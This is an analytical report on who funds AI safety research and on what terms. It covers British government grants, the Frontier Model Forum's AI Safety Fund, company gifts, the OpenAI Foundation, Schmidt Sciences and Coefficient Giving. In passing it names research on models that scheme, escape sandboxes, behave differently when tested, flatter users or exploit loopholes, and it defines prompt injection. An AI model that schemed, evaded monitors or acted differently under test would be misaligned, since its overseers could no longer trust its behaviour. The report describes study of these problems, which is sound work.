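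The lead applicant had to be employed by an organisation eligible for British public research money, so independent researchers and groups not yet registered as organisations could not apply without a host. The project also had to have a British lead. Partners abroad could receive up to 30% of the cost, but they could not take over if the lead stepped down. The British organisation had to check that these partners were eligible and pay them, which university offices do routinely but a new nonprofit would have to learn. AI Forge is stricter, since only American universities can apply.

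British public funders often pay 80% of the "full economic cost" of research, which includes a share of the organisation's overheads, such as buildings, accounts and legal advice. The institute applied this rate to subcontractors in the Systemic AI Safety Grants. If a small organisation's part of a project cost £50,000 in full, the grant would normally pay £40,000 and the organisation would have to find the other £10,000. Large universities can use fees and other income for this. An organisation that lives on grants can do it only if another funder has given it unrestricted money, so a philanthropist may be paying part of the cost of a publicly funded project.

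Payment timing is a further difficulty. The Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund pay monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, and allow one advance payment only in exceptional cases. A grantee with a six-month, £600,000 project would spend about £100,000 in the first month and could need another £100,000 for the second month's costs before the first payment arrives. Most universities could cover that £200,000 from reserves, but it would exhaust the savings of many young research groups.

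Short projects favour teams that already exist. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. The institute wanted work to begin within two weeks of a signed agreement. Applicants at its webinar pointed out that this left no time to recruit researchers, and that any delay in hiring would reduce the time for the project. A professor with a laboratory can reassign existing staff, but someone who needs the grant to hire a first colleague cannot start on time. The institute did not explain the shorter length for projects it funds directly, but the reason may be that a project that began in November would finish within a few weeks of the end of the government's financial year in March.

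These rules probably all exist because officials who spend public money have to show auditors and Parliament what it bought. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out a standard, non-negotiable funding agreement, regular monitoring and a final report, which the institute compares with the agreed outcomes. This works well for a defined research project with an end date. General support has no agreed output to compare with a report, so an official would have to defend a judgement about whether the organisation was good. Foundations routinely make such judgements, but they answer to their donors. Funding a project at a known university also limits the damage if things go wrong, because the university must account for the money and can replace a researcher who leaves.

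The checks that protect public money also make it hard for funders to support an organisation through its first years or keep a good team together between projects. They push applicants towards work whose results they can predict. Researchers often can't predict the results of work on misalignment, because nobody yet knows which approaches will work.

The Alignment Project relaxed some of these limits by pooling money. Universities, start-ups and independent teams from any country could apply, subject to checks. Partners could issue their own funding agreements, with terms that differ from the government's, and consider projects above £1 million. For-profit applicants were still subject to a £315,000 threshold in British subsidy law, which restricts how much public money a business can receive without further scrutiny. Bringing in companies and foundations let the institute select a proposal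 through a public competition and have another funder pay for the parts that the institute's own rules made difficult, especially longer projects.

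## Company money: the AI Safety Fund, company grants and the OpenAI Foundation

The AI Safety Fund, the joint programme of the four companies behind the Frontier Model Forum, has received little more than $10 million in total from eight donors. By comparison, OpenAI alone gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, or about $7.5 million. The fund is still the best record of what companies choose to support, because its managers published the rules and winners of the second round and some of its early projects have finished.

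### Who pays for the AI Safety Fund and who runs it

The four companies launched the fund on 25 October 2023 with four philanthropic partners. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists these as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The Frontier Model Forum now lists Schmidt Sciences instead of Eric Schmidt. No breakdown by donor is public, so it is unclear whether the companies paid most of the money.

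The AI Safety Fund counts as company money mainly because the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, now controls it. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund until 2025, and the Forum described this as independent administration. Meridian kept some distance from the donors, though it planned from the start to draw on the member companies' technical expertise. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund directly.

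The first round began in April 2024 and was open only to researchers Meridian invited. The grants paid for ways of evaluating the most capable models, including benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something harmful), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian promised to publish the recipients' names that July, but no list had surfaced by November 2026. Two recipients were probably SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and Nemesys Insights, a small research company, because the Forum reported in June 2025 that both had finished benchmarks with the fund's support, and applicants to the second round had submitted proposals only that January.

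The second round was an open competition. In late 2024 the fund issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images or sound that AI produces). It received more than 100 proposals and chose 11. The Frontier Model Forum announced the winners on 11 December 2025, almost eleven months after the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls had closed. The change of manager during the round probably caused some of the delay. The 11 grants totaled over $5 million, so the first round must have cost about $5 million or less, and some money was still unspent when the Forum announced the winners.

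No third round is expected. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund, which found no new grantees in 2026, takes this as a sign that the fund is winding down.

### What the fund asked for

A funder decides much of what it will fund when it writes its calls for proposals. The AI Safety Fund issued two requests for proposals (RFPs) on 18 November 2024, one on biosecurity and one on cybersecurity, with almost the same terms. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000. The fund expected most grants to fall between $350,000 and $600,000 and aimed to make eight to ten across the two subjects.

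These limits rule out most funding for general capacity. A research group can use such a grant to finish a study, but it can't promise a new hire a job beyond the twelfth month. Reviewers scored each proposal on eight criteria, including potential impact, relevance to the most capable models and the team's record, but none covered the condition the organisation would be in after the grant.

Cybersecurity proposals also had to concern frontier models in the versions that companies had released. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The biosecurity call also accepted proposals on biodesign tools, which are specialised programs for designing proteins and other biological molecules. Neither call was open to theoretical alignment work or to experiments on small models that researchers train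 themselves, both of which are common in the Alignment Project.

The restriction makes results useful to the companies quickly, but the results also go out of date quickly. Applicants to the two calls had to submit by 20 January 2025. A winner who started a year-long project when the Forum announced the grants would finish in December 2026, nearly two years after choosing which models to study. By then those models would almost certainly no longer meet the Forum's definition. Some winners may have started earlier, and a good protocol can be rerun on newer models, but a one-year grant does not pay for the rerun.

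The calls then named the research questions. On biosecurity there were six:

- whether a model could help someone hide a weapons project from the companies that supply laboratories;
- whether models make biodesign tools more dangerous;
- how well a model can act as a research assistant to someone with harmful aims;
- whether it knows ways around the controls on dangerous pathogens;
- how to remove hazardous knowledge from a model for good;
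- how to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, against people who retrain them to strip out their safeguards.

The cybersecurity call listed four questions: how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software, how much they help human attackers and defenders, how well they manipulate people through phishing and similar tricks, and how AI will change the number and cost of attacks. Applicants could propose other topics within each subject. Eight of the ten questions are about measuring or forecasting a danger, and only the last two on biosecurity are about reducing one.

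The fund was more open than the British government's programmes about who could apply. Independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply alongside universities and nonprofits, and the fund would consider people without a track record if their project was well defined. It also offered to pass strong proposals to other philanthropists if the applicant agreed.

### The eleven grants of December 2025

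The next table classifies the 11 second-round grants by title, using the rules in the first section. Every title describes a project, and some are shortened.

| Grantee | Project | Subject | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Detection of biological threats that mimic proteins | Biology | One hazard: biological threats |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity | Biology | One hazard: biological misuse |
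| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work with and without AI tools | Cyber | One hazard: cyberattack |
| Nemesys Insights | ICS benchmark and human uplift study | Cyber | One hazard: cyberattack |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Cyber and agents | One hazard: cyberattack |
| Apollo Research | Black-box monitors for scheming by agents | Agents | One hazard: misalignment |
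| University of Toronto | Sanctions in groups of AI agents | Agents | One hazard: harmful interaction between agents (doubtful) |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Agents | Many hazards (doubtful) |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Agents, probably biology | Many hazards (doubtful) |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | None of these | Many hazards |
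| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Unclear | Unclear |

Two grants are clearly about biology, and SecureBio's probably is too, since the organisation works on little else. Three are about cybersecurity, if "ICS" means industrial control systems, as it usually does (the computers that run power stations and factories). Agents are the most common subject, with five grants, two of which also cover cybersecurity or (probably) biology. No title mentions synthetic content, although the fund had called for proposals on it. The reviewers may have found no proposal good enough, or the money may have run short.

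Seven grants target one hazard, three target many, and one is too vague to classify. Depending on how the doubtful cases are classified, six to ten grants target one hazard and one to five target many. Even at the low end, most of the fund's grants went to named hazards, unlike the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The programme fits the common view of company funding well, and at least seven of the 11 projects measure a risk.

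AI companies want measurements because each has to judge, before releasing a model, whether it gives dangerous help. A benchmark costs a lot to write but little to share, so each company would rather use someone else's. A pooled fund addresses this by dividing the cost among them.

### A test for models and a trial with people

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, which experts have checked, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. They cover practical problems in viral research, such as working out why an experiment failed, and many use original photographs and microscope images. Troubleshooting is hard to learn from textbooks, so a model that does it well could make up for some of the experience a would-be attacker lacks. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the dataset.

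Nemesys Insights' benchmark on bacterial threats has about 1,000 prompts, which follow the steps an attacker would have to complete. In June 2025 the company was withholding the dataset until a review established whether publishing it would help an attacker. SecureBio and Nemesys both won second-round grants, SecureBio for agents and Nemesys for industrial systems. If both were also first-round recipients, the fund has kept two specialist teams at work by giving each a second short project. That builds some lasting capacity, though short projects are an awkward way to do it.

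Benchmarks measure whether a model can give good answers, but not whether a beginner could follow them in a laboratory, where people contaminate samples, misread instructions and run out of patience. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, therefore paid for an uplift study in a real laboratory. Novices would attempt a multi-step procedure at Biosafety Level 2, the standard for work with moderate-risk agents. One group would have access to a leading AI model and the other only to the internet.

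In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a trial that is probably this study. It compared 153 novices with and without mid-2025 AI models, and 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The subject, the two groups and the timing fit, but the Forum's announcement did not name the research team.

The percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people and five among 76, a difference of one person. A rough calculation puts the true effect of AI, with 95% confidence, between nine percentage points worse and six points better than the internet alone. The trial would probably have detected a jump in success from 6.6% to 25%, so it is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't exclude a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, which would nearly double the number of beginners who succeed.

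So many participants failed in both groups that the overall success rate is a poor measure of where AI helped. A model might get many more people through the first steps while almost everyone still fails at the last, so results for each step are more informative. The figures also don't apply to trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can tell good advice from bad, or to groups that work together for longer than a study allows.

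Developers have released much stronger models since the trial. They can rerun a benchmark on each one in hours, but a laboratory trial takes months and needs new participants, ethical approval and, in the Forum's case, a review before publication. An outside board of experts in biosafety and national security was to decide whether and when the results could appear. The rule makes sense for findings that could guide an attacker, but if a result never appeared, outsiders could not tell whether the board had withheld it for security or the study had failed.

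### Gifts of computing and smaller grants

Companies also give money and services outside the Forum. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund on 15 September 2026. According to Manifund, the fund covers researchers' hours, model usage, conference stipends and the time of experts on Mercor's platform. Its subjects include misalignment, interpretability, red-teaming methods and "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of its closed test environment. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and the money goes to their institution. Small start-ups can apply unless they sell AI training data, a rule that excludes some of Mercor's competitors.

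Nvidia's pledge of $250 million in computing power to Britain is far larger, at $50 million a year for five years. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the pledge is meant to help researchers "develop, test and strengthen safeguards". Researchers will get access through Nvidia's British cloud partners. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes the gift as part of Britain's effort to become a centre for AI governance and security.

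Most of the computing will go to the wider British research community, and an unspecified share will go to Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories. The Oxford-led laboratory works on systems that learn and adapt alongside people, and the one led by University College London explores new open-source AI architectures. Some of that work may make AI more capable as well as safer, so the $250 million is an upper limit on what the gift adds to safety research.

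OpenAI makes small grants under its own name. In August 2026 it chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 proposals and offered them $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The cash averages about $71,000 per project for six months of work. Some projects concern safety, but Yonsei University's will use AI to study how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. In November OpenAI added $2 million for a research network on AI and children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*.

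| Commitment | Stated value | Cash or kind | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, including its philanthropic partners | Over $10 million | Cash | Mostly one hazard each |
| Mercor | $5 million | Both, no published split | Mixed, mostly misalignment |
| OpenAI, policy projects | $1 million and up to $1 million in credits | Both | Mixed |
| OpenAI, children's safety | $2 million | Cash | Children |
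| Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Kind | Many hazards |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, British biosecurity research | Up to £200 million | Kind | One hazard: biological threats |

Almost all of this value is in kind, including the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Those credits and Nvidia's pledge total more than $500 million at the companies' own valuation. The cash in the table totals at most about $18 million, even counting the whole AI Safety Fund as company money and all of Mercor's contribution as cash. Adding OpenAI's payment to the Alignment Project raises that to about $26 million, or roughly one dollar in cash for every 20 dollars in kind.

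Most company grants fund work on specific hazards, but about half of the companies' contribution by stated value is Nvidia's computing, which is general infrastructure that researchers can use against many dangers. The stated values depend on prices the companies set. A credit that OpenAI values at $100 may cost it much less to provide, especially when it has spare computers.

Researchers also can't pay salaries or rent with credits. Nvidia's offer will help a laboratory with ten engineers and too few chips far more than a new group with one researcher, which will gain little until somebody else pays for colleagues. In-kind gifts are therefore worth most to teams that already have general support.

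### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could soon outspend all the other company-linked funders, but it is hard to classify because it has its own board and staff yet owns about 26% of OpenAI. One estimate in Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* values that stake at some $250 billion. At that valuation, a 1% fall in OpenAI's worth would reduce the value of the stake by $2.5 billion, nearly 20 times the sum the Foundation has so far announced for AI resilience.

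The Foundation's head of AI resilience is Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. When the Foundation appointed him, the American news station WTOP described him as still working for the company. In September 2026, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had joined its board.

The head of the programme set out four areas in June 2026 (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*), and they do not all fall in the same class:

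- **Bio-resilience** concerns one hazard, engineered pandemics. The Foundation prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. These would help against natural diseases too.
- **Cyber-resilience** also concerns one hazard. The money will go largely to protecting important organisations that cannot afford strong defences of their own.
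- **AI model safety** covers research on alignment, independent institutions that evaluate models, and public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely. Most of this is general capacity.
- **Young people** are a group to protect rather than a hazard. The first grants will pay for independent research on how AI helps and harms them.

Zaremba compares this work with the building codes, hydrants and fire brigades that cities acquired after centuries of fires. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a safe outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that he and his colleagues now regard alignment as one part of a larger task. The comparison fits general capacity better than hazard-specific grants, since a fire brigade is a permanent organisation. It also leaves out the important role of laws, which often compelled builders to follow the codes, whatever the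 builders chose to fund.

The Foundation's stated sums overlap. In June, when it announced its $130 million for AI resilience, it also expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year. It expected to invest a combined $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead", but has not said how it will divide that money. By late September, it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund.

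No list of the AI resilience grants had surfaced by mid-November, although the OpenAI Foundation has named recipients of other grants, including some in medicine. *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Foundation named 163 community nonprofits that would share $50 million. Those grants were unrestricted, so the Foundation is willing to give general support.

The OpenAI Foundation's small team may explain part of the delay. Manifund counted three people publicly named as working on AI resilience there, while the Foundation plans to give away sums that took Coefficient Giving dozens of staff to distribute. The Foundation doesn't take applications for AI safety work, so outsiders can't compare its choices with the proposals it turned down.

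### Whether companies fund what suits them

People often object that companies pay for research that suits them. A company can do this by choosing the question, without demanding a flattering result. The AI Safety Fund's ten named questions and 11 winning titles all concern what models can do or how to make them safer. None concerns what the companies do, such as whether they keep their safety promises or release models too fast because they fear their competitors.

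The fund mainly answers the objection by stating in both calls that critical views of its funders would not prevent anyone from winning a grant. This does little to support criticism itself, because the fund accepted only technical research on models. A harsh opponent of OpenAI could win money to measure how well its models hack computers, but not to study its lobbying. The fund had no grants for studying how companies behave, which some people believe is the greatest risk.

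Within those limits, the awards do not seem to have been chosen to produce results that favor the donors. If Apollo Research's monitors for scheming work, they will probably expose failures in the donors' products. FAR.AI's project, judging by its title, compares the strength of a model's safeguards with that of its attackers. Companies that wanted only good news would have had little reason to pay for either. The laboratory trial, if Hong and colleagues' paper reports it, did produce a result convenient for the donors, but nobody could have known that when the Forum funded it.

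The other safeguards are weaker than they look. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, but the calls do not set out what it forbids. In 2024, when Meridian was in charge, the fund described itself as independent of its funders. That is hard to defend now that an association founded by four of the donors manages the money. The Forum's announcement of the winners did not include the reviewers' names or the subjects of the roughly 90 rejected proposals, information that would show whether awkward ideas lost out.

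Ties between companies and grantees can also grow after a grant. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research as one of four groups that will assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts, cooling-off periods and the right to publish. Apollo's skill is the obvious reason for the choice, since few groups can do this work. But Apollo now gets research money and access from companies whose models it judges, and losing either would hurt it. Grants from funders with no stake in the companies would make it easier for such a group to publish a damaging finding.

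The OpenAI Foundation will be harder to assess than the AI Safety Fund because it involves far more money. Its plan to support independent evaluators could produce the outside scrutiny that the fund's calls for proposals left out, or it could make most evaluators dependent on OpenAI's share price. The foundation's list of grants, once published, should help show which is happening, and the most informative entries would be multi-year general support for groups that have publicly criticised OpenAI.

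## Schmidt Sciences and its open research calls

Schmidt Sciences spends the private fortune of Eric Schmidt, who led Google for a decade, and Wendy Schmidt, but it works much like a national science agency. It announces calls with deadlines, asks staff and outside experts to judge the proposals, and sends most of the money to universities. Nearly all of its AI safety grants pay for research projects with an end date, so they look more like the British government's grants than the funding for people and lasting organisations that philanthropists are commonly thought to provide.

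AI safety is a small part of the foundation's work, which also includes funding for telescopes, climate research and biology. Manifund estimates that only two of the foundation's staff work on AI safety. Schmidt Sciences' *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* reports one set of climate grants in August 2026 totalling $26 million. That is more than twice the total of the first round of AI safety grants. The foundation's wider AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses of AI and making AI more capable, so its total AI spending is a poor guide to its safety spending.

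In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences makes an economic argument for funding academics. It argues that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but have weak reasons to pay for basic findings that benefit everyone. It therefore treats safety science as a public good, which people can use whether or not they paid for it. Governments fund basic science for the same reason. This is a good argument for someone other than the companies to pay, but it doesn't show that universities are the best place to do the work, because few of them have the chips or model access that the companies have.

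### The first 27 projects

Schmidt Sciences announced the first awards from its AI Safety Science programme in February 2025, giving $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also offered computing, and OpenAI offered access to its models. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes the aim as concrete technical methods for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that they cause less harm, make fewer errors and are harder to misuse.

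The grantees hold different views of AI. Yoshua Bengio, then working on the project at the Mila institute in Quebec, believes that advanced systems could become very dangerous. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is known for *AI Snake Oil*, a critique of exaggerated claims about AI. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon sits on OpenAI's board, which is awkward because he tests language models with a grant that comes with OpenAI's help.

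The table classifies ten of the 27 projects by title. All ten are project grants.

| Project (some titles shortened) | Target |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity | One hazard: cyberattack |
| Deception and Misinformation | One hazard: false information |
| Privacy Risks in Multi-Agent Systems | One hazard: loss of privacy |
| Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games | One hazard: harmful interaction between agents (doubtful) |
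| Guardrail for Frontier Models, towards a Cautious Scientist AI | One hazard: misalignment (doubtful) |
| Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses | Many hazards |
| Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination | Many hazards |
| BenchCraft, a toolkit for making valid benchmarks | Many hazards |
| Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents | Many hazards |
| A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework | Many hazards |

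Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. An attacker could use it to steal money, leak data or spread lies, so defending against it helps with many hazards. Test set contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, which makes the model's score too high. "Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 attempts.

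Of the 27 titles, only the three at the top of the table clearly concern one hazard. Another seven are doubtful: three on groups of agents, three on alignment or on Bengio's guardrail, and one on formal verification of software, which may be mainly a defence against hackers. The other 17 target many hazards, so the share of projects that do is between 63% and 89%, depending on how the doubtful seven are counted. This is much higher than the share among the AI Safety Fund's second-round grants. A title is weak evidence about any one project, but reclassifying two or three of them would not change this result.

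Even the clearest hazard-specific award went to a professor already working on the subject. Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that Kang, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is measuring how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks. The AI Safety Fund, to which Schmidt Sciences contributes, later paid the same university for a study of the cyber risks of agents that operate computers. Li, also at Illinois, is building a virtual environment that automatically attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. She will also examine how much model access different kinds of tests require.

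Another 20 projects deal with inference-time compute, the computing a model uses while it answers a question. Models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch bad intentions by reading them. That works only if the written reasoning matches what produced the answer, and several projects test whether it does. One investigates "Hawthorne effects" in models that may recognise when they are being tested. The term refers to people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching. None of the 20 titles mentions biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

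The foundation has published no total for these 20 projects. Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). If that grant was typical, the 20 projects received about $6 million in total. Manifund's figure for 2025, $10 million across 27 grants, matches the first round alone and probably excludes these 20 projects.

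### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

The 2026 call offered much larger awards. Projects could last one to three years, and applicants could ask for either up to $1 million or $1 million to more than $5 million. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in the larger projects, where it gave priority to proposals that would be the lead researcher's main occupation. A $5 million award is more than eight times the AI Safety Fund's maximum and could keep a team together for three years, although it would still be project funding. Manifund expects Schmidt Sciences to give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026, enough for only four awards of that size.

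The call has three aims. Its research agenda, which Schmidt Sciences also posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the scientific problem in each.

**Characterise and forecast misalignment.** Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find out why models learn one goal rather than another, and which early signs predict failures after release. Developers train a model by rewarding it for meeting a stated objective. That objective may fail to capture what they want, or several goals may fit the training equally well and the model may learn the wrong one. For example, a model that learns to win users' approval will look helpful in training, because helpful answers usually win approval, but may flatter a user who is making a serious mistake.

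Schmidt Sciences wants measurements and interventions that generalise. A good test has to measure the property it claims to measure, predict how the model behaves in ordinary use, and stay informative once developers start training models to pass it. Interventions should change what a model has learned as well as what it says, and still work in situations its trainers did not foresee.

**Oversee systems more capable than people.** Human judges can't reliably reward good work they can't check. Possible solutions include breaking a hard task into parts that a person can verify, or having two models debate so that each exposes the other's errors. Most research on these methods has been theoretical, and the agenda calls for experiments to find out when they work and when they fail. This aim also covers the risks of many AI systems interacting.

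The aims include no misuse hazard such as bioweapons or cyberattacks. The AI Safety Fund asked how much a model helps a particular kind of attacker, whereas Schmidt Sciences asks how to tell whether such measurements are valid. Better methods for predicting real-world help from a benchmark score would be useful to people testing for hacking or deception as well as biological misuse. Schmidt Sciences warned applicants that it was unlikely to fund a new benchmark without a credible argument for its validity.

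The call could count as hazard-specific if the hazard is misalignment, which dominates its first aim and much of its third. But the agenda uses the term broadly, to include flattery, exploiting loopholes in a task and safety training that fails under attack, and describes misalignment as a "unifying lens" for a wider range of failures. Under a narrow meaning of misalignment, the second aim clearly serves many hazards, as does a good part of the first, since making training hold up requires knowing what it teaches. The best classification of the call is "mixed, mostly many hazards", though the awards may change that. If most of the money went to a few large projects on overseeing superhuman systems, the portfolio would be far more concentrated on one hazard than the call is.

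### One call with public, company and philanthropic money

On 11 June 2026 Schmidt Sciences opened another call with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Google.org, the company's charitable arm; ARIA, the British public agency behind Safeguarded AI; and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total at up to $10 million. The call offered two sizes of award, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, lasting one to two years.

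The call concerns what happens when agents with different owners interact. For example, one person's shopping agent might bargain with thousands of sellers' agents. Even if each seller's agent passed its safety tests alone, they could react to one another so quickly that a small error spreads through the market. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists collusion, conflict, instability and new security weaknesses among the dangers. Because these are several hazards in one setting, the label "many hazards" fits the call better than it fits some single studies of agents in games.

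Proposals could address test environments, the behaviour of networks of agents, systems for identity and reputation, or ways to monitor and stop groups of agents. According to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), the organisers regarded realistic test environments as the first bottleneck, because researchers could not compare results in the other areas without them. A shared test environment is infrastructure that would outlast the grant if somebody maintained it.

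Applicants submitted one proposal, and Schmidt Sciences managed the process. One or more of the partners would then fund each successful project and could add their own terms. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as administration and buildings, to 10% of an award, but only on projects it funds itself, so two winners of the same call could have different terms. Nobody has published how much each partner is giving. Public money from ARIA and company money from Google would appear under the same name, so counting awards by funder will require a list that names who paid for each one.

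The organisers also scored proposals on "philanthropic fit", which required applicants to identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that made commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This criterion screens out work that a company's product team would do anyway. It is less reliable when a company helps to apply it, because Google sells AI agents and may prefer to see certain problems as someone else's responsibility. It also does not cover whether a government or another foundation would have funded the work.

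### Late decisions and a change of leadership

According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards from the 2026 call, the joint call or a separate call on interpretability by 1 November. The Schmidt Sciences news list still showed none in mid-November. Decisions on the trustworthy AI and interpretability calls were due in the summer, and those on the joint call in autumn. A research group that applied in May had waited about six months without a public result.

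Some winners may already know about their awards. Universities often announce awards well after the decision, and Caliskan's 2025 award became public only in April 2026. The foundation has kept announcing other AI awards, including 28 fellowships and a $10 million humanities programme in October, so a general freeze does not explain why it has not announced these winners.

Michael Belinsky, who led the safety programme and directed the foundation's AI institute, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, in the middle of the decision period. Schmidt Sciences has not named a successor. His departure is a plausible cause of the delay, but the foundation has not explained it. Schmidt Sciences has about two people working on AI safety, so one departure can hold up tens of millions of dollars in requests. A government agency usually has more staff who can take over, though its rules make it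 slower.

### What the calls build, and what they leave to others

Most of the lasting benefit goes to university groups. Schmidt Sciences lets grantees spend on doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, software engineers and meetings, and an award can cover a project's full cost, subject to a limit on overheads. It funds long projects through one-year gifts that depend on progress, but can pay several years in advance if a university needs the money before it can hire. Professors can use the grants to train people who stay in the field, which builds general capacity that project titles don't reflect. At $370,000 each, the first awards could pay for only a few junior researchers per project.

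Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists almost only individuals, and the foundation also funds researchers directly through its AI2050 fellowships. In November 2025 it offered more than $18 million to 21 early-career and seven senior scholars, all of whom already had research careers (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Only part of their work concerns safety, since some fellows are building AI scientists and medical tools.

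People who want to move into AI safety from another job have to join a funded group. The joint call was open to independent researchers, but a winner without an employer had to find a university or charity to hold the money. For-profit companies could join projects but not lead them. The call excluded lobbying and research that mainly advocates a particular law, which rules out much of what policy organisations do.

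New nonprofits with charitable status can apply, but they can spend at most $100,000 of a $1 million award on overheads, so a young group needs another donor to cover the rest of its overheads, as it does with British public grants. Schmidt Sciences has funded nonprofits such as FAR.AI, which had general support from elsewhere.

Schmidt Sciences funded Bengio's guardrail study, a university project, in February 2025. By July he had founded LawZero, which now continues the work by developing Scientist AI with a grant from the Alignment Project, another programme that Schmidt Sciences supports. Bengio is famous enough to raise money for an organisation quickly. A less prominent researcher with an equally good result would have to look outside the foundation's calls for money to start one.

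## Philanthropic portfolios: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others

Coefficient Giving is the most likely source of money for a researcher who wants to start an AI safety organisation. In July 2026 Resolution, a new alignment laboratory, announced a Coefficient Giving grant worth 16 times what Schmidt Sciences had given its first 27 safety projects. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments more than doubled to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It reports that its separate biosecurity budget was $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

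In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its managers think that transformative AI, which they define as AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors and want organisations to be ready, because a group needs time to hire and plan before it can spend a large gift well.

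### What the public list leaves out

Most of the AI safety grants in Coefficient Giving's public database are in two funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the smaller Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. On 1 November 2026, Manifund found 88 grants for the year in these funds, worth $286.9 million, although Coefficient Giving had committed more than that in August alone.

Coefficient Giving announced but did not list three awards, to Resolution, Redwood Research and an institute for mathematicians, which account for about $240 million of the shortfall. Much of the rest is probably due to delay, because Coefficient Giving adds some grants late and backdates them, so the count for a past year keeps growing. Some grants may never appear, and the database may not include gifts from other donors that Coefficient Giving advises.

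The 2025 list also has fewer grants than reported. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the technical safety team gave $157 million that year across more than 200 grants, but the main AI fund lists only 189 grants across all purposes. The database either merges some awards or omits them.

### Five large grants

The next table applies the rules in the first section to five large awards from 2025 and 2026.

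| Grantee | Amount | Target | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | One hazard: misalignment (doubtful) | Founding money for an organisation |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | One hazard: misalignment | Growth of an organisation, terms not published |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Many hazards | Renewal and growth of an organisation |
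| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million for three years | Many hazards | General support |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million at first | Many hazards | Founding money for an organisation |

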